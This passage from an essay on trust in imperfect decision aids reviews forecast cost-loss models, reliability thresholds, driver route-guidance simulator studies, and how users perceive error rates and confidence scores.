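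Roulston and Smith then ask how high a probability should trigger a warning when false alarms make people less likely to respond. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold t, so warnings issued at 30% get 30% compliance. If every forecast probability is equally common and protection costs almost nothing, the average saving is proportional to t(1 − t²). This is greatest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The match is suggestive at best, because Roulston and Smith chose that response for its simplicity and acknowledge that nobody understands the real one well. When they assumed that high-probability forecasts were rare, as they are for extreme weather, and that users were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%.

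The model also explains why a forecast can be valuable to one user and useless to another, and Richardson uses it to explore this difference in *Predictability and Economic Value*. According to the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, a forecast is worth most to a user whose ratio C/L equals the normal frequency of the event. Without a forecast, such a user would do equally well by always protecting or never protecting, so almost any information helps. Someone for whom protection is nearly free will buy it regardless of the forecast.

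### Why no single accuracy figure is enough

A more accurate aid can be less useful. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the example of a freezing day that comes once in 30 days and causes a loss of 1 unless the user spends 0.1 on protection. A device that never gives a warning is right 97% of the time but saves nothing. A device that catches every freezing day but also gives a warning on 20% of the other days is right only 81% of the time, yet it reduces the user's average loss over 30 days from 1 to 0.68.

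Stephenson's general condition for a warning system to beat never acting is

H/F > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

where H is the share of events that come with a warning, F the share of non-events that do, r the ratio C/L and s the frequency of the event. In the example, the right-hand side is 3.2, so a warning has to be at least 3.2 times as likely before a freezing day as before an ordinary one. The condition depends on the user's costs and on how rare the event is, and an overall accuracy figure contains neither.

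Minimising average loss may be the wrong goal for someone whom one bad month could ruin. Stephenson simulated a forecasting system with an adjustable threshold and found that average loss was lowest when 8% of safe days brought a false alarm. To minimise the loss in an unusually bad month, the user had to accept false alarms on 23% of safe days.

### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid less than about 70% reliable tends to leave people worse off than having no aid. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe how Wickens and Dixon reached this estimate, then repeat the analysis with a different method.

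Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people using an aid they knew could be wrong and people with the same raw information but no aid. They scored each comparison from −2 to +2, according to whether the aid made a statistically significant difference and in which direction. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

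Rein and colleagues point out that statistical significance depends on how many people took part, so a small study can score zero despite a large effect. They used the size of the effect instead, measured as the difference in average performance divided by its standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, nine of them also in the earlier analysis, they obtained

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

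which is zero at 65%. That seems to confirm the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation between results. Aids made performance worse in just two of the 12 studies, and both came from one research group working on very similar tasks. Without those two there would be no crossing point to find.

Most of the tasks involved flying a simulated aircraft, controlling air traffic, screening baggage or searching artificial displays. The one driving study gave experienced drivers aids that were 71% and 96% reliable, and both helped. The aids in the 12 studies mostly alerted people when something was present or about to happen, so the figure is poor evidence about route advice.

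The kind of error an aid made also affected performance. One flight study tested two aids that were each 60% reliable. The first caught every problem but gave false alarms in 80% of normal cases, and it reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The second gave no false alarms but caught only 20% of the problems, and its effects ranged from a loss of one standard deviation to a small gain.

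A fixed threshold also can't be right for every user, because the inequality depends on the user's own accuracy, q, as well as the aid's, p. An aid that is right 65% of the time helps someone who would otherwise guess between two roads, but harms someone who is right 90% of the time and follows it anyway. An aid can harm people even when they are free to ignore it. Watching it takes attention, and according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

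Other figures near 70% describe what people accept rather than what benefits them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which trust grew with experience if an AI system was at least 70% accurate and shrank otherwise. In another experiment, drivers accepted traffic information that was 71% accurate.

### Measuring the loss from bad reliance

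Guo and colleagues' framework separates reliance loss from discrimination loss. Much like the cost-loss model, it evaluates people's use of AI advice by how much their mistakes worsen the outcome. If the person and the AI are both guessing, for instance, every level of reliance gives equally bad results, so deviating from the ideal level does no harm.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. A reanalysis showed that the AI was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten the participants' results in almost every condition. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' own answers.

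In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The participants followed it more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall from ideal performance was discrimination loss, which comes from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal performance from the same data, which makes it look higher than anyone could achieve, but a more cautious estimate supported their conclusions.

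Their framework is closer to the driver's problem than the cost-loss model, because it includes the person's own judgement as an alternative source of advice. But it allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, so it leaves out other options the driver has, such as stopping to check the tide or driving round the bay.

### How closely people follow the arithmetic

People adjust their checking in roughly the right direction. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that operators followed alarms blindly more often, and cross-checked them less, when a larger share of the alarms were true. In Schuler's own experiment, participants had to detect threats with an imperfect aid while also doing a tracking task. With practice, their behaviour moved towards a computed optimum. They accepted some errors deliberately, because checking less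 left more attention for tracking; the second task had raised c in the inequality.

People can still fall well short of what an aid makes possible. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if both answers were equally common, and it also estimated its own certainty. They performed close to the level of the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and they used the aid's help less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

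Even an accurately stated probability may not lead to the right choice. Nizri and colleagues start from prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Under the weighting they use for Americans, people act on a stated 95% as if it were about 86%, and on a stated 1% as if it were almost 4%. The researchers showed people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Correcting the model's probabilities to match how often it rained was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions tracked the forecasts significantly better when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers to offset the weighting, for example by showing a figure higher than 95% when the true chance was 95%. Participants' trust ratings did not differ.

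Higher stakes may not make people more cautious about unchecked advice, though they should. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the stakes and whether people had AI advice. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the advice's effect on how often people declined to answer, but it did change the advice's effect on their confidence.

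## How accurate advice must be before drivers accept it

Researchers in Berlin and Orlando could not control how often their equipment was wrong. In a simulator, experimenters can set the error rate and watch how drivers respond. Many of these simulator experiments date from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to know how accurate a device had to be before people would use it.

### Seattle and New City

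In *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings*, Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz studied how drivers responded to traffic information that was 100%, 71% or 43% accurate. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes the experiment in full.

The researchers recruited 24 men and 24 women aged 18 to 35 who were used to driving in Seattle. Each driver chose roads on a touch-screen map while a second screen played video of the chosen road as seen through the windscreen. Two of the four trips crossed Seattle, and the other two crossed "New City", an invented place with the same road network, rotated by 90 degrees and illustrated with video from elsewhere in the region. Because the networks matched, any difference in how people drove in the two cities probably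 came from what they already knew about Seattle.

Each route had seven stretches of road. Before entering a stretch, the driver had to ask the system whether traffic there was light or heavy. On the first two trips, one in each city, the answers were always right. On the last two, one group got wrong answers on two of the seven stretches (71% accurate) and the other group on four (43% accurate).

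Each trip began with a possible bonus of $15. Choosing a stretch that was not on the best route cost the driver up to $2.14, depending on the time lost, and each stretch with heavy traffic halved the remaining bonus. A driver who ran into heavy traffic twice could keep at most $3.75.

Drivers lost significantly more money on trips where they received wrong information. This doesn't show that they had stopped accepting the information, because believing a false report of light traffic would also lose them money. The penalties were also an insensitive measure. Drivers lost $9.50 on average even with perfect information and could lose no more than $13, so errors could add at most $3.50 to the average loss.

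The number of questions drivers asked is also a poor sign of acceptance. They asked about 27 per trip when the answers were accurate and 35 when they were not, although seven were enough to finish the trip. The researchers suggest that people look for more information when they are less certain. Asking was free in this experiment. *Driver Reaction to Unreliable Traffic Information* summarises an earlier experiment with 48 drivers, in which each question cost 10 cents. Those drivers spent as much on information that was 77% accurate as on perfect information.

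Before each trip, drivers also marked on a paper map the route they expected to take. Their actual routes matched these plans more closely when the information was accurate (65%) than when it was not (48%). This suggests that drivers kept acting on the reports despite the errors, and that false reports were probably still diverting them from roads they had meant to use.

The difference between 71% and 43% accuracy showed more clearly in drivers' opinions. After every stretch, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100. Trust was lower when the information contained errors, and significantly lower at 43% than at 71%. At 71%, drivers also felt that traffic matched their expectations about as well as with perfect information, but at 43% the match was clearly worse. The Federal Highway Administration report concludes that drivers will tolerate some error, and recommends that designers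 aim for more than 71% accuracy.

That recommendation is safe but not very informative, because the researchers tested no accuracy levels between 43% and 71%. Each answer could only be "light" or "heavy", so random guessing would have been right half the time. A driver who knew that a system was right only 43% of the time would do better to believe the opposite of what it reported. The experiment therefore shows that drivers tolerated two wrong answers in seven and turned against a system that was worse than guessing. It doesn't show how they would respond to one that was right 55% or 65% of the time.

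Four trips are also very few for a device people might use every day, and every driver used the accurate system before the inaccurate one. The participants' youth may matter too. *Impact of ATIS on Drivers' Decisions and Route Choice* (Abdel-Aty, Vaughn and colleagues, 1993) describes a motorway simulation by Allen and colleagues in which drivers over 55 were more hesitant than younger ones to leave a congested road.

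The system reported traffic but never recommended a road, so it was not, strictly speaking, a decision aid, and the experiment could not measure how often drivers follow advice.

### A simulator that recommended wrong exits

Bonsall and Parry, at the University of Leeds, built a simulator called IGOR (Interactive Guidance On Routes) that recommended roads to its users. Bonsall (1992) describes it in *Research Methods for the Study of Driver Response*. It ran on a portable computer and reduced driving to a series of choices at junctions. The user saw a plan of each junction, including any queues on its exits, and an instruction recommending one exit. The recommended exit was usually the start of the quickest route, but the program sometimes recommended a worse exit without telling the user. By January 1992, more than 700 people in Britain, France, Greece and the Netherlands had used it.

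Bonsall and Parry measured the quality of a recommendation as a ratio:

shortest possible journey time by the recommended route / shortest possible journey time by any route

A ratio of 1 means the advice is perfect. If the best route takes 20 minutes, an exit that leads to a 21-minute journey scores 1.05, and one that leads to a 30-minute journey scores 1.5. This measure suits driving better than a count of right and wrong answers, which would treat losing one minute and losing ten as the same mistake.

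As the advice got worse on this measure, people accepted it less often, and Bonsall and Joint call the evidence for this strong. Nobody had told the users which recommendations were bad, so they had to infer it from clues such as whether the exit pointed towards the destination, whether it had a queue, and what other drivers were doing. Bad recommendations were more likely to conflict with these clues, so at least part of the relationship reflects people spotting individual bad recommendations rather than losing trust in IGOR as a whole. Maud and Karl differed in this skill at the 100 junctions.

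Acceptance also depended on how good the earlier advice had been, and it fell as users learned the roads. *Using Travel Simulation to Investigate Driver Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Systems* (Firmin and Budhiraja, 2005) adds that the rate of this decline depended on how good users thought the guidance was. According to Abdel-Aty and colleagues, users seemed better at telling good advice from bad as they neared their destination. People who wanted the shortest route accepted more advice than those who wanted the quickest, even though IGOR's recommendations were normally meant to save time.

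The IGOR simulation probably made it too easy to judge advice. Users could study each junction for as long as they liked, while a real driver has a few seconds. They also moved instantly between junctions, so someone who ignored good advice never had to sit in a traffic jam as a result. The results are better evidence of which cues people use than of how often real drivers would use them.

### Human guides and stated percentages

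Ma and Kaber tested whether the source of the directions matters. They had 20 people drive through a simulated suburb, following road signs and directions that were 100%, 80% or 60% accurate. Some participants got the directions from a person on a mobile phone, and the others from a display in the car. In another condition, participants got no directions and answered a telemarketing survey instead.

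Participants expected more of the machine than of the person before using either. Their trust fell as accuracy fell, somewhat more steeply for the machine, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 people divided between the two guides, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence about algorithm aversion, the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's.

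Driving errors became more common as the directions got worse, but people made the most errors with no directions. So even directions that were wrong 40% of the time seem to have been better than none. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the drivers without directions were given a telemarketing survey instead, which is itself a distraction.

In all these experiments, drivers discovered the errors for themselves. A company could instead tell customers how accurate its product is. In *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes tested whether such a figure changes how people drive. Forty-one students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to the hospital. They studied the best route for 12 minutes, then drove twice, once after hearing that the navigation aid was 75% reliable and once after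 hearing that it was 95%.

The aid's stated accuracy had no significant effect on speed, distance, time or success. Thirteen students ran out of time with the "75%" aid and eight with the "95%" aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Practice had more effect. The average run took 551 seconds on the first drive and 442 on the second, and the number of students who ran out of time fell from 15 to six.

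Kennedy and colleagues had predicted that people would comply more with the aid they believed was more reliable, but they measured driving performance. A student who knew the route could have ignored the aid and scored well however reliable the aid was said to be. The experiment suggests that a percentage heard once has little effect compared with direct experience, but it can't show whether the students believed the percentage.

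### Trust against self-confidence

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray offered an explanation for who accepts advice. Their participants ran an industrial process and could leave part of it to automatic control or take over by hand. Trust in the automation explained only some of these choices, and predictions improved when the operators' self-confidence was also measured. In general, people handed over control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and otherwise worked by hand.

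The rule resembles the calculation in the previous section, but it uses the driver's impression of how often she and the phone are right instead of their actual accuracy.

The Federal Highway Administration experiment applied the rule to driving by subtracting each driver's self-confidence from their trust. Trust was about the same in the two cities, but self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in New City. By this rule, a driver with a trust score of 74 and average self-confidence would accept the system's information in New City but prefer her own judgement in Seattle, even though the system was identical.

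On the last two trips, average trust stayed above self-confidence among drivers whose information was 71% accurate and fell below it among those whose information was 43% accurate. In the comparison between cities, trust fell below self-confidence only for inaccurate information in Seattle. Drivers also paid higher penalties in Seattle, even when every answer was right ($10.34, against $8.67 in New City). They asked a similar number of questions in both cities, so they seem to have made less use of the answers in Seattle. The researchers suspect that people on familiar roads discount new reports, or average them with what they remember of the traffic.

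If the same driver needs more accurate advice near home than in a strange town, there is no single level of accuracy at which drivers start to accept it. This fits the Berlin trial, where according to Firmin and Budhiraja about 62% of users almost always used the guidance in unfamiliar areas and about 23% did so on familiar journeys. In a related study, 76% of people preferred directions to plain traffic information in unfamiliar areas, compared with 13% in familiar ones. People who know the roads mostly want information that helps them decide for themselves.

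Subtracting one rating from the other assumes that ten points of trust matter as much as ten points of self-confidence, which nobody has established. The differences were also erratic. On the second trip, the two groups' scores moved apart even though both had so far received only perfect information. Use may also lead to trust, rather than the reverse, because people who have already decided to use a system may talk themselves into trusting it.

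### Players who ignored perfect advice

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an experiment that is even harder to reconcile with the rule. Army scientists and researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran an online game similar to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In each round, players could choose to open advice from a program. Some players had a version that always recommended the best move, and others had versions designed to make mistakes. Some versions also gave reasons for their suggestions.

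Two-thirds of the players' decisions differed from the program's advice, no matter how many mistakes the program made. If the game offered two moves per round, like the prisoner's dilemma, random choices would have differed from the advice only half the time. The players therefore seem to have had firm preferences of their own that conflicted with the best strategy. Some players may never have opened the advice, so some of their decisions may have differed from it without being overrides.

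Players who thought they knew the game well used the program less, even after the researchers controlled for its accuracy. They also performed significantly worse than players who claimed to know less, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts for people whose self-confidence is high and undeserved. These players paid little attention to how accurate the program had been, so making it more accurate would not have persuaded them to use it.

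It is harder to explain why the least competent players neglected the program's suggestions when they were the most likely to say they trusted it. Lee and Moray's rule can account for this if those players trusted themselves even more. But that explanation is unconvincing unless someone measures both kinds of trust before the players choose, and the experimenters asked about trust only after the game. James Schaffer, one of the Army scientists, suggests more simply that people may be dishonest about their behaviour or unaware of it.

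The study is better evidence about self-confidence than about navigation. A player who ignores a good suggestion only collects fewer points and may never learn there was a better move, whereas a driver may end up in the wrong town after ignoring good directions.

### How trust falls and recovers

In Battelle's first simulator experiment, with 48 drivers, trust rose over two trips with perfect information. On the next two trips, it fell when the report for a stretch of road was wrong and recovered when the report was right. The later experiment found the same pattern, but trust recovered less among drivers whose information was 43% accurate.

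One might conclude that frequent errors make trust slower to heal. The order of the errors allows a simpler explanation. In the 71% condition, the wrong reports came on the second and sixth stretches, with three correct ones in between. In the 43% condition they came on the second, fourth, fifth and sixth, so the driver had far fewer correct reports from which to recover. Suppose that a driver starts at 80, that each wrong report costs her 15 points of trust, and that each correct one restores 5, up to a maximum of 80. (These numbers are invented.)

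| Stretch of road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% accurate | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Trust afterwards | 80 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 65 | 70 |
| 43% accurate | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Trust afterwards | 80 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

The driver's trust ends at 70 in one condition and 30 in the other, although it falls and recovers at the same rates in both. To show that repeated errors slow recovery, an experimenter would have to give drivers different numbers of incorrect reports, followed by the same long run of correct ones.

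In *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, Fox (1996) proposed an experiment with help from Boehm-Davis. Drivers in a realistic simulator would meet ten forks per trial, each with one congested branch, and a device would recommend the other branch 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. One group would start at 40% and work up, another would start at 100% and work down, and a third would meet the four levels in mixed order. If trust depends only on recent accuracy, all three groups should trust the 80% device about equally. If early errors reduce trust for a long time, the group that started at 40% should trust it less. Fox also planned to record both compliance and trust at every fork, because earlier studies had measured only one or the other.

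The proposal was meant to test Muir's theory that people start with high trust in a machine, lose it when the machine disappoints them, and regain it only with difficulty. Muir also expected bad experiences to reduce trust more when more was at risk. The results from the Seattle drivers did not clearly support this. A false report of light traffic could cost drivers half their remaining bonus, while a false report of heavy traffic carried no such risk, but their trust was almost the same after both (68.8 and 71.3, respectively). Battelle's earlier experiment had found a difference, but the researchers consider the later result more reliable because the kind of error in the earlier experiment depended on the route the driver chose.

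How easy a task looks may affect drivers' trust more than the consequences of getting it wrong. Kennedy and colleagues cite work by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson in which automation lost more trust by failing at tasks that people found easy than by failing at hard ones. A driver might forgive a phone that misjudges a traffic jam five miles ahead, but not one that tells her to turn into a street she can see is closed. The obvious mistake makes her doubt the phone's competence in general, even if it delays her only a few seconds.

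Trust is probably harder to regain outside the laboratory than in simulator studies. The Seattle drivers could not enter a road without asking the system about it, so even those who had stopped believing it still saw every correct answer. But a driver who switches off her phone's navigation after a bad turn no longer sees its advice, so her trust may stay low for months while the product improves.

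### Where the studies disagree

The experiments give conflicting results on whether people accept less advice as they get to know the roads. Bonsall and Parry found that they do. Allen and colleagues showed drivers slides of a real motorway in southern California, asked when they would leave it, and found that familiarity made no difference. They suspected that their "familiar" drivers did not know the surrounding streets much better than the others.

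Part of the conflict comes from the word "familiar", which Bonsall and Parry used to mean having driven an invented network several times within the experiment, and Allen and colleagues used to mean knowledge that people brought with them. The Seattle experiment was designed to separate the two. Outside knowledge did harm, as the higher penalties in Seattle show, but repetition did not. Penalties fell slightly, from $9.80 on the first trip to $9.20 on the second, and trust held steady.

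Another difference might explain the result on repetition. IGOR's users could receive bad advice on any guided journey, so by the later ones they had reason to be wary. The Seattle drivers had received only correct information by the end of their second trip. Repetition may reduce acceptance only if people keep meeting errors.

Invented road networks also make it hard to tell what people have learned, because users get to know the roads and the device at the same time. Firmin and Budhiraja ran into this problem in Leeds when they gave volunteers increasingly detailed maps over several simulated journeys. They kept the guidance as good as possible until the last journey, when they made it worse. They concluded that acceptance depends on familiarity, the quality and credibility of the advice, and the driver's personal characteristics. But by the time the volunteers had the most detailed maps,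 they had also used the guidance the longest.

Whether errors do more harm on familiar roads depends on the measure. The Federal Highway Administration report claims they do, and drivers' ratings support this, since trust fell below self-confidence only in Seattle, the familiar city. But inaccurate information raised monetary penalties less in Seattle than in New City. The researchers attribute this to a cap on penalties, which Seattle's drivers were already closer to reaching. That explanation is plausible, but it means the penalties can't confirm the claim.

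Familiarity with a route can make drivers seem more compliant with advice. In *Drivers' Response to In-Vehicle Route Guidance Information Systems*, Gotts and Bonsall (1993) had 18 people make three trips through parts of Leeds that they hardly knew. On one trip, an experimenter in the back seat secretly triggered directions from a speech synthesiser. Drivers kept closer to the recommended route when they were given directions, but also when they had made the same trip once before. As a driver learns the best route, her compliance rate may therefore rise even though she relies less on the advice. For this reason, Bonsall argues that researchers need to know what drivers would have done without the advice.

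## Why perceived and actual reliability come apart

The Seattle drivers encountered wrong reports so often that their trust followed the system's accuracy fairly closely. Phone navigation today probably makes serious mistakes far less often, and drivers never learn about some of them, so their experience is a poor guide to how reliable the navigation is.

### Errors too rare to notice

Suppose that a phone makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 trips, such as directing the driver onto a flooded road. If every trip carries the same risk, the chance that she meets no such mistake in 300 trips, or five months at two trips a day, is

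0.999^300 ≈ 0.74

If a phone makes a serious mistake on one trip in 1,000, then among 1,000 drivers who each make 300 trips, about 741 would encounter no serious mistakes, 222 would encounter one, and 37 would encounter two or more. If each driver estimated the error rate from their own trips, the 741 would put it at zero and the others at one in 300 or higher, more than three times the true rate. The estimates would average one in 1,000, but no driver's estimate would be correct, and about three-quarters of the drivers would trust the phone too much.

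Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much a flawless record proves. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n trips in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 flawless trips, the driver can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A phone that failed more often than that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But one that failed once in 200 trips would still produce it 22% of the time, so she can't rule that out.

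She would need 3,000 flawless trips to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. That would take about four years, and by then the map and the routing program would have changed. To bring it down to one in 100,000, the error rate for advice like that about the tidal causeway, she would need 300,000 trips, or about 400 years of driving.

### Feedback about one road only

Even frequent errors can escape notice if a driver sees only how long her own route takes. Suppose that on Monday her phone sends her round the ring road, which takes 20 minutes, as predicted. She is satisfied, but the road through the centre would have taken 15. On Tuesday an accident blocks the centre, and the phone sends her round the ring road again. It is full of diverted traffic and takes 35 minutes, which annoys her, but the centre would have taken 50. She has misjudged the advice both times, and she would not discover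 this from another hundred trips like these.

Overriding the phone gives the driver no better information. If she had driven through the centre on Tuesday, she would have learned that it was blocked but not that the ring road was quicker. Because drivers see only the route they take, those who always follow the phone and those who always ignore it can both keep thinking they are right.

The company that runs the app could often fill this gap, because other customers' phones are travelling along the road she rejected. After the trip, the app could show her how long that road would have taken. But she would have to trust the company's figure, and the company has an interest in how the comparison turns out.

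People who ask a language model for advice often have little to check it against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 answers from ChatGPT and three similar products, each paired with the user's next message. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. Of those answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time, and otherwise carried on.

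That figure only roughly measures how often people check, because the transcripts don't record searches that users made elsewhere, and some may lack links that users saw on screen. A check that does appear in them may not produce useful feedback, since a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

### Where errors cluster

An average error rate can be correct and still mislead almost everyone. Suppose that 98% of a driver's trips are in town, where the phone makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 trips, and 2% are on remote roads, where it makes one in 25. The overall rate is about one in 1,000, but about four-fifths of the mistakes happen on the remote roads.

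Of her 300 trips, 294 are in town. She comes to trust the phone highly on those trips, and she trusts it just as much on a mountain road, where a mistake is 200 times as likely. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution. She is also less likely to know the mountain road than her own streets, so she is less likely to notice if the phone is wrong there.

New closures and large vehicles can also make a navigation app less reliable than it seems. A map that correctly shows a bridge as open becomes wrong when the council closes it. An app that plans routes for cars may ignore the bridge's height, so a lorry driver can learn little from car drivers' satisfaction with it.

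*Interaction Weaknesses of Personal Navigation Devices* (2010) gives some evidence that errors cluster. Hipp, Schaub and colleagues mounted five portable devices in one car and drove 162 kilometres between Ulm and Munich, with several deliberate detours. They counted a message as false if it conflicted with the driver's intended route, and 43% of messages were false. On the city detour, almost all the false messages came in the first few minutes, while the devices were still giving instructions to turn round.

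Only 3% of messages came as a surprise, but these were potentially the most dangerous. Hipp and colleagues attribute them to poor satellite reception. After one driver stopped for petrol beside the motorway, the device mistakenly placed the car on the opposite carriageway and told the driver to leave at the next exit and turn round.

The 43% is not an ordinary error rate, because no device could have known that the driver wanted a detour. The devices are also old, and the test did not cover large vehicles or new closures. But the test does show that a driver could have learned very little from a single percentage about when to be careful.

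### Steady performance and monitoring

People also watch an aid less closely when its performance never changes. The classic evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

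The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected the misses very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

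Some people in the constant condition had a routine that performed badly throughout, so high accuracy can't be the whole explanation. When an aid performs steadily, whether well or badly, its user has no new reason to check it but always has a reason to check the steering and the fuel. A driver is in the same position because watching the phone is never her only task.

Parasuraman and colleagues call this effect "complacency", which implies that people monitored less than they should have, but detection rates alone can't establish that. If the routine catches most malfunctions and the steering needs constant attention, checking the routine less often may be the best policy even though it means missing some failures, and Schuler's participants made this trade deliberately.

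Drivers who monitor the phone less also notice fewer of its errors, so it seems more reliable to them. Automatic rerouting makes errors easier to miss. If the phone announces a turn too late and the driver goes past it, the phone displays another route, and she may never realise that anything went wrong.

### Obvious errors

When people do notice an aid's errors, they can lose more trust in it than the errors justify. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A decision aid also gave a verdict. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

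This changed when the experimenters explained why the aid might err. Students who received an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation did not reduce the number of errors, so it could replace under-reliance with over-reliance. An explanation is safer if it also helps the user predict where the next mistake will occur.

Dzindolet and colleagues' result concerns errors in general, but Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that obvious errors, such as failures at easy tasks, damage trust more. This can make the less reliable of two aids seem better. In a hypothetical comparison over 1,000 trips, one phone makes ten mistakes and a driver notices one of them, while another phone makes four and she notices three. The second phone is more reliable, but a driver judging from experience would choose the first.

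Perceived reliability can change even when the advice doesn't. Schaub, Hipp and colleagues (2012), in *On Credibility Improvements for Automotive Navigation Systems*, had 42 people watch a video of a drive at a desk while using one of two navigation displays. When the car left the recommended route, one display kept directing them back to it, and the other let them pause the guidance. People with the pause button rated the system's reliability at 4.33 out of 5 and the others at 3.62, a significant difference, although the button didn't improve the routes.

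### Confidence scores

A device could display a confidence score with each piece of advice, so that users would know where errors are likely before they encounter one. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% is right nine times in ten. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, notes that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, giving many wrong answers high confidence scores.

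Correcting the scores may have little immediate effect. In the rain experiment by Nizri and colleagues, correction cut the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency from about nine percentage points to less than one, but had little effect on people's decisions. In a second experiment, on loan approvals, it cut the gap from six points to less than one, yet people's decisions followed the corrected forecasts slightly less closely than the uncorrected ones. But each participant saw just 20 cases, far too few to notice a nine-point gap, so the experiments can't show what better calibration would achieve over a year of use.

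With enough feedback, people can correct for inaccurate confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's choice of the most common colour and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

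| AI's confidence scores | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI almost as well as they learned to read the standard one. Reversed confidence scores were much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

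Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the accuracy that the user expects at that confidence, b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the score. At the start b averaged 0.60, so people took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each verdict, b and w shift in proportion to g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong.

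Participants in this experiment encountered about 25 AI errors in 50 trials. If drivers learn in the same way from a phone that fails once in 1,000 trips, g is almost always 1 and b rises slowly until the failure. The experiment is some evidence that people can learn from errors, but little evidence of how they would cope with rare ones.

Confidence scores that change what people accept don't necessarily improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of the high-confidence advice than of the low-confidence advice, but their decisions were no better because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI. It also describes other work in which hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that confidence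 was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers, though it also cites a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis.

A low score is useful to someone who has a better option. A driver in an unfamiliar town may not have one, so the score helps her only if it prompts her to stop and check.

### Explanations

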